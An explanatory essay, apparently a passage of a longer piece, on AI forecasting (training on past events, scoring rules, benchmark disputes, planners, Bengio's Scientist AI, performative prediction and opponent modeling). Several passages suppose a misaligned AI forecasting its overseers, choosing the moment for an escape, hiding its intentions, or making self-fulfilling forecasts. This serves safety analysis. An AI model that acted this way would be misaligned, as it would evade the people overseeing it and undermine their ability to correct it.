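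A forecasting edge can produce large gains when it is used many times, though the market limits the gain from each bet. In a case from 2026, the founder of a forecasting startup told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, doubling the money about every two weeks. Superior accuracy probably explains only part of this, since the best AI forecasters were at most as accurate as the best people. Alexander also credits speed and diligence. A person might need hours to find a mispriced bet and hours more to decide how to bet on it, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week.

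At the same rate, another seven months would have brought in more than $100 billion. The founder didn't expect anything close to that, because the AI had already used up most of the mistakes that were easy to profit from, and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. A misaligned AI's advantage could shrink in the same way if its overseers fixed each weakness it used and rival systems went after the same opportunities. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects AI prediction systems to compete in this way within governments and between adversaries.

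However, a misaligned AI might need to succeed only once, and a forecasting advantage can earn a lot of money before it disappears. Two million dollars is far less than the $10 billion in Gooen's example, but it would be enough to rent a great deal of computing power.

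## How AI forecasters are trained and how accurate they are

The objection's second premise is that work on forecasting builds the abilities a misaligned AI would need. Most of this work is training models on questions with known answers and building scaffolds that help them do research.

### Training on events that have already happened

Forecasters learn from outcomes, but waiting for outcomes is slow. Developers avoid the wait by using past events that the model doesn't know about. A language model's knowledge stops at some date, so it has to predict anything later as if it were still to come. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a version of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, in this way:

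1. They freeze a collection of dated news articles at some day, such as October 1, 2024. An automated system uses the articles up to that day to write a yes-or-no question about the following days or weeks.
2. The model receives the question and relevant news from before that day, but nothing later.
3. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this four times, usually with different results.
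4. A separate model, which can read later news but never sees the forecasts, finds out what happened. The researchers drop questions that it can't settle with confidence.
5. A formula scores each forecast against the outcome.
6. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make well-rewarded behavior more likely, strengthens the reasoning that led to above-average scores and weakens the rest.

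Suppose the question is whether a court will block a merger by November, and the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Turtel and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the court blocks the merger, the forecasts score −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, for an average of −0.45. Training then favors the reasoning behind the 70% and 80% forecasts, which scored above that average. If the court allows the merger, training favors the reasoning behind the 50% and 60% forecasts. Training on a single question can therefore reward a bad forecast that scores well by luck, but luck tends to average out over thousands of questions.

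### Rewarding honest probabilities

Statisticians call the Brier score "proper" because it rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. It works as a training signal even if a model has nothing like a sincere belief. If 100 questions look alike to the model and 70 of the events happen, its average score improves as its answer approaches 70%. Training therefore pushes the model toward the true frequency, which makes it calibrated. It can then do better only by finding differences among the 100 questions, which improves its resolution.

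The logarithmic score is also proper but penalizes extreme confidence more when it is wrong. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 90%. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −2.3, so the 99% forecast gets twice the penalty.

A proper score can still produce dishonest forecasts if the training method distorts it. A common method divides the scores in each group of attempts by their spread. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a model's forecasts are close to 10%. Raising the forecast by one percentage point improves the Brier score by about 0.018 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.002 if it doesn't. The second case is nine times as common, so the two effects cancel out and the forecast stays at 10%. Dividing by the spread makes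 the two effects equally large, so the more common case outweighs the other and the forecast drifts toward zero. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the spread made models overconfident, although their top answer was right about as often as before.

### What training achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 5,120 questions and then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus:

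| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, trained to forecast | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures. The trained model also outperformed one with seven times as many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But before training, the model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to everything, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

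Much of the improvement probably came from better calibration. The Brier score includes the squared calibration gaps. If the gaps were the same size at every confidence level, they would have added about 0.047 to the score before training and 0.011 after, which would explain a little over half of the improvement. The rest would come from better resolution.

Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal because a model that guesses is often right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model mostly on questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who will be Ukraine's next prime minister. One language model wrote three candidate questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. Another removed unclear questions and edited out hints. About 52,000 of the 745,000 candidates remained. Over 40%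 of the questions selected for editing had contained the answer. When the researchers left such hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for them.

Chandak and colleagues also had to change the reward. They began with a version of the Brier score that gives a model with confidence q in its answer 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. A model whose stated confidence equals its chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p². On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, that is only 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for each right answer raised the expected reward for the guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't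 depend on the stated confidence, so a model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right.

On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model 15 times its size. Training also improved the model's calibration on tests of general knowledge and science, which don't involve forecasting. This is some evidence for the objection's second premise, because a misaligned AI with better calibration could better choose when to misbehave. However, the tests didn't measure how well the model judges its own chance of getting away with misbehavior.

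The models in both projects were given their evidence. Ye and colleagues instead trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search an archive of dated news, read articles and run calculations. It forecast the same event on several dates, with more news available each time, so 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket provided 3,965 training tasks. Compared with training on one date per event, training on several helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome and by 0.017 on those made in the last three days.

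Overall, the training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the scores in the table.

To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to several models that couldn't search. Every model scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles the trained system had found than with those the untrained one had found. When both systems read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and with no articles it scored 0.035 better. So training improved the search for evidence a little and the judgment of probabilities much more. The trained system still did worse than the crowd, typically giving about two-thirds as much probability to what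 actually happened.

Tests on past events can overstate a model's accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The evidence given to the model may include information from after the forecast date, or the model may have learned the outcome in its original training. The second problem may have affected the results of Turtel and colleagues. Their test questions start in February 2025, but Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and, as Chandak and colleagues point out, has no official knowledge cutoff date. Still, the model's poor score before forecasting training suggests that it didn't know many of the answers.

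### What a scaffold adds

Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, relies heavily on its scaffold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system first splits a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It might look up when the two sides next meet and how long similar strikes lasted if the question is whether a strike will end this week. It then retrieves recent information and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts from what remains, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

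A much simpler scaffold can also do well. Metaculus runs bots that receive a news summary and one set of instructions. Under these instructions, the model must state how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be yes, and one way it could be no. The instructions also say that the world usually changes slowly. In spring 2026, the best of these bots finished in the top 20 of 173.

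Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but can't make up for a weak model. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This doesn't prove that extra sources help, since the makers of winning bots may also have been more careful in other ways. Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good. According to Wilson, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals in summer 2026, while a team of all 274 did far worse.

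### The dispute over ForecastBench

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An automated system generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the gap in accuracy between each leading system and the superforecasters could be due to chance. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers usually conclude that a difference is real, so the results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

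The human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. To compare them on market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on the questions it answered. Ranking it above the superforecasters assumes that the market was equally hard to beat both times. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

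Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. It also thinks many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are too easy to answer from databases. Its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data. It has not found language models equal to superforecasters on such questions, though it admits its sample is small.

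The most serious objection is that AI forecasters may be copying the market price, which ForecastBench shows them. Forecasts by one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some forecasters will beat the market by luck when so many try. Without it, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so their uncorrected results are still some evidence that they can beat the market.

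The benchmark compares forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price shown to the forecasters. Dominus describes the comparison price as the one the forecasters were given, which makes the test sound easier than it was. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 did better than they would have by copying the older price, though this count doesn't adjust for luck.

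The prices help weaker systems. On a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some used them in their reasoning.

If AI forecasters get much of their accuracy from human crowds, a misaligned AI would be worse at predicting things that no market covers, such as its own overseers' plans. ForecastBench can't measure how much worse, because it doesn't have results for its best systems both with and without the market price.

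Forecasters can be more accurate than market prices. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races and the market had 0.101 (lower is better), with one race still undecided. The sample is small, and it amounts to even fewer independent tests because a national swing affects many races at once.

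### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human benchmark. It asks ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions as the bots and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. It then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

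| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The spring data are more compatible with a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true score, ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

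Individual professionals have kept more of a lead over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In a separate Metaculus tournament open to anyone, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen, one of the competing companies.

The Metaculus results are the better evidence that AI has caught up, because the people and the bots answered the same questions at the same time. But the questions covered events at most a few months away, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters are still weaker at conditional forecasts.

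### What this training rewards

The reward in these projects depends almost entirely on the stated probability and the outcome. A model can earn a higher reward by learning how often similar events have happened, finding better evidence and not exaggerating its confidence. A misaligned AI could use all of these skills to judge whether a plan would work.

Training on events that are already over doesn't reward a model for changing the world. A model that predicts the end of a strike, for example, can't improve its score by helping to end it. The score also doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation is, so the model gains nothing by persuading anyone. Nor does it gain by hiding anything from its overseers.

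This separation is weaker in some cases. Ye and colleagues' system learns to choose searches, follow up on what it finds and write code, which takes some planning, though only for research. A model might also have learned to persuade or deceive in earlier training, and forecasting practice wouldn't necessarily remove those skills.

A model trained on live events could improve its score by making its predictions come true, if people acted on its forecasts or it could act itself. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail could cause customers to withdraw their money. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring training that uses feedback from deployed forecasters, but their experiments covered only past events.

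## From forecasts to plans

It takes very little extra code to turn an AI forecaster into a planner. The program asks the forecaster what would follow from each possible action and picks the action with the best answer:

1. State the goal and how much each possible outcome is worth.
2. List the actions available now.
3. For each action, forecast the probability of each outcome if someone takes it.
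4. Multiply each probability by the outcome's worth and add up the results.
5. Take the action with the highest total.
6. See what happens, then go back to step 2.

Suppose the donors who want to end colds learn that their money has a 4% chance of halving colds if it goes to nasal sprays, 6% if it goes to vaccines and 9% if it goes to cleaner indoor air. If nothing else matters to them, the program picks cleaner air and requests new forecasts next year.

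Forecasting practice mainly improves step 3. Whoever runs the program supplies the goal in step 1, and an ordinary language model can suggest the actions in step 2.

### Signs and causes

Step 3 needs the probability of an outcome if one does the action, which statisticians write as P(outcome | do(action)). This can differ from an ordinary conditional forecast, written P(outcome | action). In the example of elections and the economy, a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then tends to continue. Here are some invented numbers:

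| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this economy | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Who wins the election doesn't affect the economy in 2027. If someone could decide the election, the chance of a bad economy would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% either way. But the economy is bad in 49% of the cases where the Democrats win and 29% of the cases where they lose. A planner that relied on those two figures would spend money on defeating the Democrats without making a bad economy any less likely.

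A misaligned AI could make the same mistake. It might notice that AI systems that ask for more access usually get it and conclude that asking works, when these requests succeed because only trusted systems make them. If it then asked, it would reveal its intentions and gain nothing.

Forecasting experts told Alexander that an AI could build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the example, it would compare the parties separately for a bad and a good 2026 economy, find no difference in either case, and conclude that the winner doesn't matter. Ten yes-or-no background facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the background facts include the important common causes of the action and the outcome, and leave out anything the action changes. If the winning party affects the economy through a tax law,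 for example, comparing only cases with the same tax law hides that effect.

Companies already sell forecasts of this kind. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single run, so the two answers are consistent. FutureSearch added an explicitly causal version after Alexander sent it a draft of *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Nobody has published a study of how accurate such causal forecasts are.

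### What planning several steps ahead costs

With five options at each of four steps, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences. Alexander paid $8 a forecast, so forecasting each sequence once at that price would cost $5,000. A government or a large company could easily afford that, but ten steps would make almost 10 million sequences and cost $78 million.

Planners can avoid most of this cost by dropping weak options early. A program that keeps only the two best partial plans after each step needs 5 forecasts for the first step and 10 for each of the other three, for a total of 35 forecasts, or $280. But the program may miss a good plan that starts badly.

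Errors also accumulate over the steps of a plan. If a planner forecasts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all the steps right in 66% of four-step plans (0.9⁴) but only 35% of ten-step plans. A planner that checks the result of each step can correct a mistake before building on it, unless the mistake is irreversible. For a misaligned AI, alerting its overseers could be an irreversible mistake.

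Small forecasting errors matter more when a program compares many plans. Suppose all 625 plans have a 50% chance of success, but the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The plan with the highest forecast will then seem about 80% likely to succeed, because it is the one whose chances were most overestimated. A forecaster perfectly calibrated on these plans wouldn't have this problem, since plans it rated at 80% would succeed 80% of the time. Better calibration therefore makes a planner more effective, though calibration on news questions may not carry over to unusual plans.

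### How well AI answers "what if" questions

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best people on ordinary questions, but not on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts and didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. In November 2026, experts told Alexander they expected AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasting. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expects better measurements within a few months.

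Causal forecasts are even harder to test, because nobody can observe what a different action would have led to. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) solves this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run on.

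They tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison predicted the altered games better, on average, when they knew about the change. Average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the models could work out something about the effects of an action, but the gains were small.

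A check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question, although the altered games may also have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if".

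The models also did badly at long range, which matters for plans with many steps. Their average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, again worse than always answering 50%. They also underestimated disasters. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a model estimated amounts that a civilization's treasury would have only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest ranges, the treasury fell below them about half the time.

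These results may understate what AI can do now, because the models date from 2025. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules, so the results don't measure how well a model would plan against people who adapt. Models that did well in the game tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world data questions, but the correlation was only moderate (0.43).

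### The case that a pure predictor is safe

A system that only reports probabilities might have no goal of its own to plan for. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several colleagues based a safety proposal on this idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, without trying to bring anything about. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build it, thinks agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

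Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument for the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that ordinary language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating human text, and then learn to please people because training rewards answers that people like. The Scientist AI would instead learn from text that records who said what. "This vaccine is safe" would become "the company said that this vaccine is safe", and the model would have to estimate separately whether the vaccine is safe. It could then explain people's goals without adopting them.

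Training would also never reward the model for what happens after people read its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training forecasters on past events is similar in this respect. But today's AI forecasters start out as ordinary language models, so they may already have the drives that worry Bengio and colleagues.

The argument ends with an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

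chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and C to be small because nothing in training directly favors harm.

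They have not measured either number. C could be large if training for accuracy tends to produce a hidden planner inside the model, since a single goal could coordinate all the false answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to show up in the system's explanations or cause errors that training penalizes. But they admit that a model may know things it never puts into words.

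If the argument is right, better forecasting could make AI safer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says this design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because both come from honest predictions. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. In July, LawZero received computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, notes that critics think the technology may arrive too late to matter.

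### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a bank's customers trust a forecaster that publishes the bank's chance of failing. If it says 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it says 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the expected Brier score, p(1 − p), where lower is better, is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A forecaster that chose between them to get the best score would therefore say 99%, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

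*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns that a predictor of this kind would push the world toward whatever is easiest to predict, and points out that dead people are more predictable than living ones. If people refused to act on forecasts that looked terrible, the predictor would do best by finding a predictable future that only looked good. People can also make a bad forecast come true against their common interest. For example, a shareholder who hears that the share price will fall is better off selling, even if all the shareholders would prefer that nobody sold.

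*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score may be dishonest. The paper calls a forecast honest if the forecaster still believes it after taking its effects into account. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point in the forecast. The honest forecast is 25%, because 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 25, and its expected Brier score is 0.19 (lower is better). A forecast of 0% would be dishonest, since the bank would still have a 10% chance of failing, but its expected score would be 0.10.

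A model trained only on past events might never do this, because training gave it no reason to account for such effects. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training also gave it no reason to ignore them, so nobody knows what it would do once its forecasts start to affect events. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the danger could arise if a model searches through possible forecasts and compares their expected scores, whether its developers designed it to do so or it learned to.

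Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Ask about a world where nobody sees the forecast.** People could commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask what would happen in that case. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because other AI systems might predict the hidden forecast and act on it.
- **Make predictors compete.** *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum contest. If each predictor's reward is its score minus its rival's, making the world easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains.
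- **Report every consistent answer.** *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) would have the predictor give a set of values, so that it can't choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. For the bank, the set would have to cover both 5% and 99%, which wouldn't help customers much.
- **Let separate code choose.** In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and a program outside it chooses between the consistent ones by rules that people can inspect.

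The last remedy would let people save the bank by telling the program to prefer the less harmful forecast. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system which picks forecasts because they lead to good results is effectively an agent. The design still involves this choice, but puts it where overseers can check it.

### A predictor inside an agent

Even an honest predictor with no goals can make an agent more dangerous, because a misaligned AI could ask it questions and use the answers in its own planning. Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover agents built on top of their predictor, or people who misuse it. Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent and still be safe, but that would apply only to agents built to his design, and other developers could build theirs differently.

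Planning with an honest predictor can go wrong even if the goal is harmless. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor that forecasts what a security camera will show. If a planner uses it to find an action that will keep a diamond visible in its vault, the planner might choose one that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would be correct, but it would only cover what the camera shows, and the user wanted to keep the diamond. The more actions the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that produces the right camera image without protecting the diamond.

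The list of actions can also be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues consider a language model that predicts what text would appear in a given situation. If it is prompted for a plan far better than any human could write, it may predict that the most likely author is a powerful AI, possibly a misaligned one, and write what that AI would write. The most likely source of a brilliant chess game similarly changed from a person in 1990 to a computer by 2022. In LawZero's design, a neutral estimator checks the ideas that another part of the system generates. If those ideas included a harmful plan written to look harmless, the estimator would have to recognize it.

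## Predicting events and modeling an opponent

Event forecasting predicts outcomes that don't depend on the forecaster, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Opponent modeling predicts the behavior of a particular agent, who responds to what the forecaster does and may expect to be predicted. For example, a burglar who thinks the police will watch the rich part of town goes somewhere else. A forecast of the burglar's route mainly helps people who want to stop the burglar, while a rain forecast helps anyone who hears it.

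The distinction matters because a misaligned AI would mostly need to predict its overseers, and practice at forecasting events may not teach it to.

People can react to a forecast without being opponents, as the bank's customers did. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, like the honest 25% forecast for the bank.

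This can work even when a forecast undermines itself. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, but supporters stay home when victory looks certain. In a simple formula from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), publishing a forecast f changes the chance from p to 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(f − 0.5)², so more extreme forecasts pull the chance closer to 50%. If the forecaster publishes 90%, w is 0.64 and the chance falls to about 64%. Publishing 78% lowers the chance to about 78%, so the forecast is right. The voters react to the forecast, but they aren't trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

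There may be no useful forecast of what an opponent will do. If a soccer player hears which way the goalkeeper expects the ball to go and always shoots the other way, any forecast that favors one side is wrong. A forecast of 50% can be right, but only if the player then picks a side at random, and it doesn't help the goalkeeper choose which way to dive. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

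### Three goalkeepers

Suppose a goalkeeper faces 100 penalty kicks, half to the left and half to the right, and has to choose a side before seeing where the ball goes. The keeper saves 40% of shots when diving to the correct side and none when diving to the wrong side.

| Keeper | Forecast | How often right | Brier score (lower is better) | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the kicker | Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 20 |
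| Reads the kicker | 80% for one side | 80% | 0.16 | 32 |
| Reads the kicker but exaggerates | 99% for one side | 80% | 0.20 | 32 |

The keeper who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gains nothing from it, with a Brier score of 0.25. The keeper who reads the kicker is also perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The whole improvement comes from resolution, and so do the 12 extra saves. The keeper who exaggerates has a worse Brier score than the keeper who reads the kicker, but they dive to the same side on each kick and make the same number of saves.

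A goalkeeper facing a penalty has to dive somewhere, so calibration makes no difference. A misaligned AI can usually wait, so calibration affects whether it tries something risky, such as an escape. Better resolution in its predictions about its overseers helps it find the best moment to act.

Calibration and resolution probably also differ in how well they transfer between subjects. Calibration is partly a general habit of not overstating confidence, and Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice improved it even on science questions. Resolution depends more on knowing the subject, so a goalkeeper who has studied a thousand kickers can't use that knowledge to predict interest rates.

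### Kickers on film and kickers on the field

Researchers have trained AI systems to predict which way real penalty takers will shoot. *Predicting Soccer Penalty Kick Direction Using Human Action Recognition* (Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues, 2025) used video of the kicker's movements and left out the ball's flight. Its best model picked the correct side 63.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the goalkeepers in the same matches. *Predicting Penalty Kick Direction Using Multi-Modal Deep Learning with Pose-Guided Attention* (Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe, 2025) reached 89% with a different method and a dataset of 755 kicks, using only what happens before the player touches the ball.

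The lead over goalkeepers in Freire-Obregón and colleagues' study is smaller than it looks. Their clips include eight frames after the kick, when a keeper would already be moving. Of the kicks that didn't go down the middle, 303 went right and 229 went left, so always predicting "right" would have been correct 57% of the time and would also have beaten the goalkeepers.

Always diving right would be a bad plan in a real match because kickers would notice. The kickers on film were trying to fool a human goalkeeper and did not know about the program, so predicting them is event forecasting, even though each was a goalkeeper's opponent at the time. If goalkeepers used the program, kickers would learn to disguise the movements it relied on, and nobody knows how much of the 89% would remain.

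A good statistical forecast of an opponent can stop working once the opponent realizes you have it, as happened to Chelsea in the 2008 Champions League final. In *How I cracked Chelsea's strategy in Moscow*, Manchester United's goalkeeper, Edwin van der Sar, says he thinks Chelsea had worked out that he dived to his right 60 to 70% of the time. They kept shooting to his left, and for most of the shootout it worked. Then he noticed the pattern. Before Chelsea's seventh kick, he pointed to his left to tell Nicolas Anelka that he knew where the ball was going. Anelka shot to van der Sar's right instead, and van der Sar dived that way and made the save that won the match.

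Some penalty kickers are much more like events than others, because they don't react to the goalkeeper. Freire-Obregón and colleagues cite a study in which players chose a side in advance for 78 to 86% of kicks and ignored the goalkeeper. For the rest, they watched the goalkeeper and reacted. Goalkeepers' misleading movements work best against kickers who are watching them.

### I think that you think

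Opponent modeling can involve several levels of reasoning about the other side's reasoning. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, number these levels in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider, just as a goalkeeper wants to choose the same side as the kicker. At level 0, a player only learns what the other usually does. At level 1, a player models the other as a level-0 learner, and so on. For a kicker who usually shoots right, it goes like this:

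| Level | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeper: this kicker usually shoots right | Dives right |
| 1 | Kicker: the keeper thinks I'll shoot right | Shoots left |
| 2 | Keeper: the kicker thinks I expect a shot to the right | Dives left |
| 3 | Kicker: the keeper thinks I think he expects a shot to the right | Shoots right |

More levels of reasoning aren't always better. A level-2 keeper beats a level-1 kicker but loses to a kicker who simply shoots to the usual side, because the keeper dives left and the ball goes right. The best level is exactly one above the opponent's, so a player has to work out from the opponent's behavior how deeply the opponent is thinking.

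A player can also win without thinking about minds. A goalkeeper who notices that a kicker leans left before shooting right can use that pattern without knowing what the kicker believes. Xie and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a model wins, whether it predicts the opponent's next move, and whether it tracks what the opponent believes. Other researchers have asked models about their opponents' beliefs more directly. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), for example, Payne put models in simulated nuclear crises and asked them, among other things, what the enemy thought of them.

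An opponent can defeat every level of reasoning by choosing at random. Under game theory, penalty takers should do this, and professionals come close to it. LSE's *Improving the odds of winning in professional football* describes research by the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta on thousands of penalties. About 60% of shots went right and 40% left, and about 80% of the shots to each side scored, so kickers couldn't have done better by favoring one side more.

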